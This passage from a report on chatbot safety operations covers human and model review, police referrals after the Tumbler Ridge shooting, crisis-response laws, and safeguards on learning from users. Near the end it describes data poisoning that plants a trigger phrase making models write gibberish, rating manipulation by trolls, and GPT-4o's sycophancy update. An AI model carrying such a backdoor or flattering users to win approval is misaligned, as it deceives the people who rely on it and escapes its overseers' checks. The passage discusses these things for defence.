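3. The system deletes any group with fewer than a set number of conversations or users.
4. Another model names the remaining groups, and staff see only the names and the counts.

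Suppose the city's chatbot gives a false eviction deadline in ten of its 10,000 daily conversations, and the system hides any group smaller than 50. If staff run the analysis on a week of chats, they will see a group of about 70 questions about eviction deadlines. They still need to find out that the answers were wrong, perhaps by asking the chatbot the same question.

The minimum group size protects privacy by hiding rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A minimum of 50, for example, would hide a single resident who plans to attack a neighbour. The models can also leave a personal detail in a description or put a conversation in the wrong group. Aggregate analysis can replace much of the reading of ordinary chats, but it cannot help a specific person.

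### What reduces reviewers' errors

Some of the best evidence supports adding test cases to the review queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. In each block of 250 real searches, a tenth contained a T. The students found more of these real targets, and false alarms stayed rare, when the researchers added 50 more searches with known targets and told the students afterwards where each one was.

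The benefit depended on the test cases resembling the target. When students looked for both T and O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the test cases. Eye tracking showed that the test cases drew students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the screen. An operator that seeds its queue only with obvious death threats should therefore not expect reviewers to get better at noticing subtle encouragement of self-harm.

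Becker and colleagues concluded that test cases work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the gain. This helps to reconcile their result with the finding by Caruso and colleagues that feedback after every trial makes the shift in criterion larger. Feedback on every real case nearly always confirms that the case was harmless, which teaches the reviewer to expect harmless cases. An operator should give immediate feedback on the test cases and discuss the real ones in regular summaries. Summaries did not enlarge the shift, although that finding rests on a single publication.

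To make 10% of the cheap filter's queue harmful, the operator would have to add about nine test cases to every 100 real ones. A reviewer who handles 120 cases a day would see about ten test cases, so after two weeks the operator would have 100 results and could estimate her recall to within about eight percentage points. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain. However, test cases are bad for reviewers' welfare, because each one adds to the disturbing material they see.

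An independent second reading can catch what the first missed if the two readers' errors are unrelated. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that errors in a simple letter search were largely random. Someone who missed a target once was no more likely than usual to miss it in the same display again. If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful cases at random, only 9% will get past both. Becker and colleagues note, however, that experiments on double reading have produced mixed results. A coded threat or a missing part of the conversation would also mislead both readers.

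When two people review the same case, the second must not see the first's verdict, or the readings are no longer independent. A second reading doubles the work, so it makes most sense for severe categories and for a random sample of dismissed cases.

An operator can also hide the machine's score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The case for this is partly indirect. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the person decided after receiving the machine's advice, and extra information beside the advice didn't help. If the score is hidden, the operator can at least see what the reviewer would have decided alone. Hiding the score is different from making people wait before they answer, which failed to remove the effect of rarity in the experiments that Becker and colleagues review.

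Hiding the filter's score from reviewers is not enough if the queue contains only flagged cases, because reviewers then know that the filter flagged every one. Sorting by score reveals even more, since the highest-scoring cases come first. The operator can shuffle cases within each batch of similar urgency and mix in some conversations that the filter passed. Reviewing those conversations also shows what the filter misses.

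Rotation changes reviewers' tasks before their attention fades and limits their exposure to the worst material. There is less direct evidence for any particular schedule, so an operator should choose one by comparing reviewers' recall on test cases at different hours of the shift. If a reviewer catches 85% in the first two hours and 60% in the sixth, shorter shifts would help more than another hour of training.

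Specialist queues are common. *QUEST* (2021) describes how Facebook assigned cases by content type, language, region and suspected violation, so that one queue might hold possible hate speech from a single market. The paper doesn't show how much this improved accuracy, but the research on rarity gives a reason to expect a gain. Fifty threats scattered among 50,000 cases make up 0.1% of what reviewers see, but if a classifier sends 45 of them to a queue of 1,000, they make up 4.5% of that queue.

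Having reviewers specialize helps accuracy most, but it may also do them the most harm, because specialists in threats or child abuse see little else. The operator can train several small teams for each severe category and rotate them between that category and easier work.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long chat in seconds, in many languages, at any hour. It doesn't get bored, and if it judges each conversation separately, earlier harmless cases can't shift its standard for what counts as harmful. It also spares people from reading disturbing or private material. For these reasons, operators increasingly use models for work that moderators used to do.

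AI models can check posts against written rules well enough to be useful but not well enough to work alone. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, on whether posts broke a community's or Facebook's written rules and, if so, which rule. Their performance was moderate. Laya often detected a violation but failed to identify the right rule. Giving the models similar past decisions improved their performance, although Laya gained much less than Jev.

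Choosing the wrong rule matters a great deal if the operator suspends the user and has to explain why, but less if the only question is whether a person should look at the case.

Models are better suited than human reviewers to measuring how common harm is, because people would need thousands of hours to label a random sample large enough to contain many rare harms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that has measured daily, for more than a year, the share of views that go to forbidden content. The system samples risky and widely seen items more heavily, has a language model label them, and corrects for the uneven sampling. Staff check the model against examples with known answers.

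The correction weights each item by the inverse of its chance of being picked. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, the system could label one in 50 of the 50,895 flagged conversations and one in 5,000 of the rest, about 3,000 in all. The flagged sample would contain about 18 harmful conversations, each counted as 50, for a total of 900. One of the other 100 harmful conversations would appear in the sample only about one day in fifty, and would then count as 5,000. The estimate is therefore right on average but varies widely from day to day.

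Small labelling errors are also serious, because each unflagged conversation counts as 5,000 in the estimate. If the model wrongly labels one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, it will make about two such mistakes a day among the 1,990 unflagged conversations, which raises the estimate from 1,000 harmful conversations to about 11,000. Having people check everything the model labels harmful fixes this, and here that means at most a few dozen conversations a day.

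Manickavasagam reports the system's results only in relative terms, because the actual rates are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate they are.

A model that reviews another model's work may share its errors. The two may have learned from similar text, come from the same company or be versions of the same model. Both may, for example, be weak in Tamil or lose track of harm in a long chat. Both also process the hostile user's messages, so an attack that confuses the filter could confuse the reviewer too. Because a model's mistakes come largely from how it interprets a given text, asking it twice is a much weaker check than asking two people.

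An operator can measure how often the AI reviewer misses the same harmful conversations as the filter by collecting ones the filter missed, from user complaints, random reading and authorised attacks, and giving them to the reviewer. If the reviewer recognised 95% of harmful conversations in an ordinary test but only 40% of these, it would be good at clearing the filter's false alarms but poor at finding the harmful conversations the filter missed. Choosing a reviewer from another developer may reduce the overlap, but the operator would need to run the same test to find out.

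Adding human reviewers to an AI reviewer helps only if they contribute something the AI doesn't. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) shares Green's doubt that having a person present is enough. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving people and AI the parts of a task that each does clearly better, but only three of their 106 experiments tested this, and the average gain of 0.22 standard deviations was not statistically significant.

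The city might have a model clear obvious false alarms and translate messages, and have people handle crises, appeals and cases where the filter and the model disagree. People would also read a random sample of what the model cleared, because otherwise nobody would notice if it began to clear the wrong messages.

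## Acting when a conversation signals danger to a person

A reviewer who recognises a real threat still has to decide whether to close the account, tell a parent, call the police or do nothing, and any of these can turn out to be wrong. In April 2026, OpenAI described how its staff make such decisions, eleven weeks after a mass shooting in Canada by an 18-year-old whose account the company had banned the previous June.

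### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out a procedure for handling possible violence in steps. Each step receives fewer cases than the one before, and its staff have more information.

| Step | Decision | Who or what decides | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Whether a person should look | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and lists of hashes | What the user writes and how the account behaves |
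| Review in context | Whether to dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a closer look | Trained reviewers | The flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time |
| Risk assessment | How serious the danger is | Investigators, with mental health and behavioral experts for difficult cases | Additional context, judged against structured criteria |
| Referral | Whether to tell the police | OpenAI does not name a decision-maker | Whether the assessment shows an imminent and credible risk to others |

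A ban and a police referral depend on different facts. OpenAI bans users who break its rules on violence, closes their other accounts and lets them appeal. It tells the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk that the user will harm someone else, so it does not report most of the users it bans. Someone who demands instructions for a weapon out of bravado breaks the rules but may endanger nobody, while a man who describes his rage at his former wife for weeks and then asks for the bus times to her new address may endanger her without breaking any rule.

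OpenAI may notify parents when its system and its reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager, but only if the parents have linked their account to the teenager's. The notice contains only what the parents need to support their child, and they cannot read the chats. Since July 2026, linked parents also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

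OpenAI gives no time limit for any of these steps. The city in the earlier example promised that a duty worker would open a crisis case within five minutes. An operator that refers only imminent dangers needs a similar promise, because an attack may happen while a case waits two days in a queue.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had spent several days describing scenes of gun violence, and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. According to Financial Express's summary of that report, some of them thought the messages pointed to a real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the company's standard for reporting, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The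 company's leaders decided not to report it. Fortune (2026) describes the same debate but relies on the Journal, so it does not corroborate the story. OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged the account, had people review it, banned it, and judged that the case fell short of its standard.

On 10 February 2026 the former account holder killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an education assistant before killing herself. Nine people died, including the shooter. At least 25 people were initially reported injured, and the later figure is 27, including two with gunshot wounds.

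After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and reported the account to them. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, disclosed this on 26 February in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI did not refer the account in June because reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". That is narrower than the test the company's spokeswoman described, which was credible and imminent risk. Few people type out whom they will attack, how and when, so reviewers looking for a plan will seldom find one, even in a dangerous person's chats. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible for this reason, and that it would refer the account if it discovered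 it today.

She did not give the date of the change. OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago", but it did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the new criteria took effect. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened its criteria before 10 February, it could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned and found this one in time to warn the police. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that on 5 March Solomon asked for this kind of recheck, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year. Any operator that loosens its referral criteria should recheck its old cases the same week, which is manageable because the list is finite and reviewers have already done most of the reading.

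Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken guns away, which the owner later got back. A report about gun violence from the same address might have led them to act, or only to visit again. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man with conspiring in the attack, alleging that he and the shooter discussed preparations from November 2025, five months after the ban. If so, there may have been no plan for OpenAI's reviewers to find in June.

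A test of imminence excludes warning signs of this kind, since the danger may be months away. But a ban ends the operator's view of the account, so the reviewer will probably never have better evidence than on the day she closes it. As a step between a ban and a police report, an operator could describe the case to a police threat-assessment team without naming the user, and identify the user only if the team thinks the case is serious. OpenAI could not notify parents in June 2025 because it did not introduce parental controls until that autumn.

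If the Journal's account is right, the employees who wanted to warn the police recognized the risk but had no power to act on it, and so lacked one of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues describe. An operator could let any two trained reviewers make a referral, or require a manager who overrules them to record the reasons. Either rule would produce some unnecessary referrals, but an investigator could later see who had decided what.

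### The apology and the lawsuits

Canadian officials pressed OpenAI for more than a letter. Solomon said in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) that by 10 April Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to the company's protocols and was writing a report on them. On 24 April Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), a local news site, published a letter from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. A spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that the letter was authentic.

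Victims' families sued at the end of April, and witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more lawsuits at the start of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

The province filed its own suit in the US district court in San Francisco on 21 September, with Altman among the defendants. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the province accuses the defendants of negligence, of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and of selling a defective product. The province and the local school district want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent a similar attack. They claim that one phone call to the national police, the RCMP, could have prevented the shooting. The province also alleges that OpenAI's safety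 team recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders, including Altman, overruled the team.

These are allegations, and most of the evidence needed to test them is private. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to let provincial officials see the conversations. Without that evidence, the public cannot judge how far the June messages fell short of the old standard.

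### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. That is about 15 a week, or one in the quarter for every six million of the service's 1.2 billion weekly users.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 200 referrals is too many or too few, because the company published neither the number that proved justified nor any estimate of how many dangerous users it missed. Suppose the police found that 100 of the referrals involved real danger. OpenAI would have found 80% of the users planning violence that quarter if there were 125 of them, but only 2% if there were 5,000.

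Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI also did not say which countries' police received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or how many it had made in earlier quarters. The earlier figures would be especially useful because the company changed its criteria. A jump after the change would at least show how much the new wording altered reviewers' decisions.

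OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that the referrals work. One is about a farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of talking to ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. Until the court case ends, it is weak evidence of a foiled plot. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A reply can change what a message means, so the exchange classifiers described earlier read both.

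The dates also fit poorly with OpenAI's claim. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so police must have arrested him around 20 June. The referral that led to his arrest therefore cannot be one of the 200 that OpenAI made from July to September. The other report was about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

OpenAI already publishes exact counts in *Trust & transparency*, which lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data between January and June 2026. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, but OpenAI decides when to report a threat of violence. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that it has not committed to any particular figures. The most useful figures would show how many cases reviewers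 opened, escalated and referred, what the police found, and how many users carried out attacks after reviewers had decided against a referral.

### The case against a lower bar

When companies report more users to the police, as people understandably want after a tragedy, they also report more people who were never going to hurt anyone. In an invented example, 100,000 users a quarter write something violent enough for a reviewer to open a case, and 20 of them are planning an attack. With a strict threshold, the operator refers 200 users, including ten of the 20. With a lower threshold, it refers 5,000, including 16 of the 20. The lower threshold identifies six more attackers but sends the police to 4,794 more innocent people, or about 800 for each extra attacker.

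Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm of a miss compares with the harm of a false alarm, as in the threshold rule given earlier. It also depends on how many reports the police can handle. If they can properly investigate only 500 of the 5,000, the lower threshold may leave them less time for the strongest cases.

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects more wrongful flags as OpenAI tightens its rules. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath, and that innocent people struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. Chatbot users at similar risk include novelists, people who role-play, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who describe violent thoughts because the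 thoughts horrify them. OpenAI acknowledges that a police visit based on weak evidence can cause distress.

Beyond false alarms, the privacy objection concerns how far monitoring could spread. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues that if chatbot companies must monitor users and report suspicious remarks, the same logic would cover emails, text messages and documents in online storage, and so nearly everything people write. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that a company should be accountable for following a sound process. Geist would require OpenAI to publish its escalation standards and an annual total of its disclosures to the police. If the standards proved too strict, government could then develop uniform ones.

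A lower bar could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot that might have helped them. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. In a British survey, about a third of respondents had used one for emotional support in the past year. Someone with violent thoughts who expects a visit from the police may stop mentioning them, or switch to a program that no company reviews. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because people who say nothing leave no record. Patients still confide in doctors who must report serious threats, which suggests that clear rules, explained in advance, do less harm than unpredictable ones.

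In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante argues that Parliament should impose a duty on AI companies to report threats. Health professionals must report a patient who seems to pose a serious threat, and banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, but AI companies set their own standard and face no penalty for getting it wrong.

The comparison fits some features of those duties better than others. A psychiatrist forms a view of the patient as they talk, as Leyton-Brown notes, whereas a chatbot's reviewer reads a transcript from a stranger. Canadian banks send their reports to a specialised agency that analyses them, rather than to the local police. Canadian ministers and OpenAI reportedly discussed a similar arrangement after the shooting, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should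 know.

An intermediate body of that kind would ease the main difficulty with a legal duty to report, which is that a company penalized for each missed threat but not for false reports will refer every doubtful case. If experts screen the referrals first, the company can report more without officers being sent to thousands of homes. Users would still lose some privacy, and the experts would need enough staff to keep up.

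### When the person in danger is the user

A warning about violence may protect someone who doesn't know they are in danger, but in a suicidal crisis the person at risk is the user, and the chatbot's next reply may be the fastest help available. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to offer local crisis services, to encourage contact with a professional or someone the user trusts, and in the most serious cases to direct the user to emergency help. The company's standard for police referral covers harm to others, and in August 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In April 2026 it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for it to notify. Too many users are in suicidal crisis for staff to respond to most of them, as the earlier staffing calculation showed.

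The best-known lawsuit over such a case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. By their account, the system scored 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, and the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They allege that no flag ended a conversation or led a person to step in.

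OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

If both sides' figures are accurate, the detection worked but the response did not change. A single message that scores 50% is weak evidence, but several hundred from one person are not. At OpenAI's estimated rate of one message in 2,000, a typical user would have to send about 750,000 messages to produce 377 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The comparison is rough because self-harm flags and OpenAI's later estimate measure slightly different things, but the gap is so large that a simple count of flags per user would have shown it.

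OpenAI's defence also suggests a rule for escalation. Showing a helpline number once is sensible, and repeating it may help. But if a user has seen it 20 times and the flags are still increasing, the automatic response has failed and a person should read the conversation. An operator can count how often the number was shown without a new classifier.

Courts will have to decide how far such a failure caused a death, with limited help from research. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, according to JCOTS. The commission's report finds growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional harm, but little evidence that particular design features cause it across the population.

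### What the law requires in a crisis

JCOTS counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 American states in 2026, and 16 of those states had passed legislation by the end of July. Most of these laws are meant to reduce emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. Operators must have and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notices they issued in the previous year. People injured by a violation can sue.

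SB 243 does not require a person to read or join the conversation. An operator could comply by sending an automatic notice in response to each of several hundred flagged messages. The annual reports will have the same weakness as OpenAI's count of police referrals, because the number of notices means little without knowing how many users needed one and how many then called for help.

The law excludes chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, and it probably wouldn't cover the city's advice chatbot either. JCOTS doubts that lawmakers can usefully separate companion chatbots from the rest, since people also turn to general chatbots for comfort. A resident who asks the city's chatbot about eviction may be in as much danger as someone talking to a companion chatbot.

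China's regulators proposed a much more demanding rule. Their draft measures on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. The operator also had to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and had to collect those contact details at registration for children and elderly users. The final rules took effect in July 2026 and may differ from the draft, so an operator in China needs to check whether they include the takeover clause before deciding how many people to hire.

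The clause would be expensive. If a service has 10 million weekly users and OpenAI's 0.15% applies to them, 15,000 people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At half an hour each, taking over those conversations would require 7,500 hours of work a week. If staff can concentrate for 30 hours a week, the operator would need 250 of them, all trained in crisis support, with more working at night than if shifts were spread evenly. A smaller operator could have a person take over only when the user states an intention to act soon or the helpline notices have plainly stopped working, and leave the other conversations to the chatbot.

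## Controlling what the system learns from its users

A conversation that hurt nobody when it took place can still do harm later if the operator trains on it. In the city's specification, a data reviewer stands between residents' conversations and the next monthly version of the chatbot. She can do that job only if the city divides the learning loop into steps and can stop at any of them:

1. Choose which signals from users may change the system.
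2. Hold new data apart from the data the city already trusts.
3. Screen and label it.
4. Limit how much any one person can influence the result.
5. Train a candidate version offline while the live version runs unchanged.
6. Compare the two versions.
7. Have named people approve or reject the candidate.
8. Release it to a few users, then to more.

The last three steps should also cover changes to the chatbot's written instructions, because these can change its behavior as much as retraining. xAI blamed such an update for offensive posts by its chatbot Grok in July 2025.

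### Choosing the signals

Chatbots can learn from users' ratings, corrections, complaints and messages, but some of these improve them much more than others. Before Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in 2022, it paid people to talk to an earlier version and tried training on different kinds of feedback. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that people judged 33.2% of the earlier version's replies to be good. Training on thumbs up and thumbs down raised this to 37.8% at best. Training on corrections of the step that had gone wrong, such as a better search query, raised it to 42.0%, and combining the two raised it to 47.0%.

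Members of the public give poorer feedback than people who are paid for it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users in real chats gave little positive feedback and frequent negative feedback, especially late in a conversation. The prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than random ones, possibly because users are pleased when they talk a chatbot into something it should refuse. ChatGPT users surveyed in *Constraining Participation* (2024) mostly sent feedback about the chatbot's performance and less often about harmful, biased or misleading replies, although OpenAI had asked for reports of risks. A lack of complaints is therefore not evidence that a chatbot is safe.

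Users can judge a chatbot only by what they can see. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) paired an AI agent with simulated customers who couldn't see whether it had completed their task. A second model used the customers' reactions to choose which attempts the agent should learn from. It interpreted the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Similarly, a resident who thanks the city's chatbot for an eviction deadline doesn't know whether the deadline is right.

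Replacing users with a language model that judges the replies would lose information. In tests with deliberately corrupted replies, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that revisions made with the user's feedback fixed more of the problems than revisions made without it. But the model acting as judge preferred those made without it.

Some feedback should change the system only for the person who gave it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one user message can call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable reason for a lasting change. If a resident reading on a phone asks a city's chatbot for shorter answers, the city should shorten only her answers.

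The city could let ratings influence the tone and layout of answers, have the chatbot take its facts only from the housing department's own texts, and never train it to imitate what residents write.

### Holding new data apart

Operators should hold new conversations and ratings in a separate store before the chatbot learns from them, and record the date, account and user permission for each. If the operator bans an account for organised abuse on the 20th of the month, reviewers can still delete everything that account has contributed since the 1st. A chatbot that updates live would already have learned from it. The delay also gives reviewers time to spot patterns that no single conversation shows, such as 300 new accounts rating the same reply on one evening.

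The South Korean chatbot Iruda shows why it matters to record whether people have agreed to the use of their messages. Its developer, Scatter Lab, released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The company withdrew it about three weeks later, after it made hateful remarks about lesbians and other minorities and gave out what looked like real people's personal details. Scatter Lab had built Iruda from private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps, which analysed couples' chats. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, partly because those people had not properly agreed to this use.

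Hostile users harassed Iruda, but the people whose messages leaked had never tried to teach a chatbot anything, so screening out hostile users would not have protected them. Labeling each message with what its writer had agreed to would have kept most of the data out of the system.

### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website in August 2022. The company wanted the bot to improve by talking to them, but planned to train it in large, separate rounds, not during live conversations. Users could rate each message, and a thumbs down opened a menu of reasons. They could also see what the bot had stored about them and refuse to share a conversation. A classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's messages and the bot's replies, and the bot changed the subject if a message or reply looked unsafe.

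Users rated only about 7% of the 9,197 messages that the largest version sent, liking 4.0% and disliking about 3.0%, for a total of roughly 640 ratings. Twenty people leaving ten ratings each would have added 200, nearly a quarter of the new total.

To check the ratings, Shuster and colleagues asked paid workers to judge messages that users of a smaller version had rated. The workers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. These figures probably understate the accuracy of the likes and overstate that of the dislikes, because the researchers counted a message as disliked if any one of three workers disliked it.

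Workers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor. They judged 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of all user messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Users who wrote one unsafe message were more likely than others to write another.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, turned this last fact into a way of cleaning data. They trained a small classifier on 200 messages with labels of "safe" or "unsafe" from about 20 simulated users. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so 40% of all labels were wrong. The best method worked as follows:

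1. Split the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and have it label the part it has not seen. Repeat until every message has a predicted label.
2. Compare the predictions with the labels the users gave.
3. If a user disagrees with the predictions too often, discard everything from that user.
4. From the remaining users, discard only the individual messages where label and prediction disagree.
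5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

The figures below are error rates on clean test data, with safe and unsafe messages given equal weight.

| Method | No trolls | Half are trolls who mislabel 80% of messages | Half are trolls who write disguised abuse and mark it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
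| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Discard all troll data perfectly | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Evaluating both the user and the message cut the error from 31% to 12%, and increased the error by only one percentage point when there were no trolls. But nearly half of the data the method discarded in the main test was not troll data.

The last column of the table covers trolls who wrote only disguised abuse and marked it safe. Against them, all three cleaning methods did worse than no cleaning. Ju and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so the model learned to treat it as safe and then judged other users by that standard. An operator can reduce this risk by adding staff-labelled examples of the kinds of abuse that are hardest for its filters to detect.

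The researchers also tried the idea on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 users and found that a user's average score helped identify low-quality messages there too. They did not study repeated rounds of learning, in which one round's mistakes become part of the next round's model.

### Limiting any one person's influence

Suppose an operator is choosing between two reply styles, each with 50,000 honest ratings. Users approve of style A 70% of the time and style B 72% of the time. A group that prefers A then adds 4,000 coordinated approvals of it.

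| Ratings counted | Approvals | Ratings | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, honest | 36,000 | 50,000 | 72.0% |
| A, honest | 35,000 | 50,000 | 70.0% |
| A, plus 4,000 coordinated approvals | 39,000 | 54,000 | 72.2% |
| A, plus one approval from each of 400 accounts | 35,400 | 50,400 | 70.2% |

The 4,000 approvals are only 4% of all ratings, but they change the choice from style B to style A. If they come from 400 accounts and the operator counts one rating from each, A gains just 0.2 points and B still wins.

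The limit can be higher than one rating per account. The group needs about 3,570 extra approvals to put A ahead of B, so its 400 accounts would fail at eight ratings each and succeed at nine. The operator can also require a clear lead. With all 4,000 approvals counted, A leads by 0.2 points, which is less than the margin of error of about half a point. A careful operator would call this a tie and not adopt A, but would also miss that users really preferred B.

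A limit per account gives the group a reason to use thousands of accounts that each rate once. The method of Ju and colleagues would struggle to judge these accounts, because its simulated users had about ten messages each. Inviting users at random to give ratings, instead of accepting ratings from anyone, avoids much of this problem. If a service has a million users and the operator invites 50,000 of them, only about 20 of the 400 accounts will be invited. Many honest users will ignore their invitations, so this protection leaves the operator with a smaller sample.

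Some attacks need very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues planted malicious documents in the text on which models first learn language, so that the models would write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents did not work reliably on models of any size tested.

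The researchers don't know whether the same small number would work on larger models. They expect more harmful behavior, such as ignoring safety rules, to be harder to plant, as earlier work found. Their main experiments tested the first stage of training, not later training on users' chats, although the full paper found similar weaknesses there.

Even with those doubts, the result weakens the common defence that a group supplying under 1% of the data can't matter, because the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share. The city collects about 300,000 conversations a month, so 250 would be less than 0.1% of them. The city's other safeguards still make such an attack harder. If screening removes 90% of hostile conversations, the attackers need 2,500 to get 250 through, and if the city trains on at most five conversations per account, they need 500 accounts. They would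 need far fewer if they found a kind of text that the screening always missed.

A model with such a fault would also pass most ordinary tests, because it misbehaves only when the phrase appears. The city therefore needs to know which conversations each version was trained on and to keep the older versions.

### Comparing the candidate with the live version

The operator should test the candidate and the live version on the same questions during the same weeks, because users' standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes by people who compared answers from two anonymous models. Among pairs of models that had not changed, the share of English-language votes for "both are bad" rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, and it rose in every other language studied. An operator that compared a candidate's votes in June with the live version's in March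 might conclude that the candidate was worse when only the voters had changed.

The comparison also has to include a measure that the training did not reward. If an operator trains a model to earn users' approval and then tests whether they approve of it, a good result shows only that the training worked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that an update had made the model overly flattering and agreeable because the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. GPT-4o then ran ChatGPT for about 500 million weekly users. Within a week, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the decisions behind the update.

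OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that users' ratings had probably made the model more sycophantic, because people sometimes favor agreeable replies.

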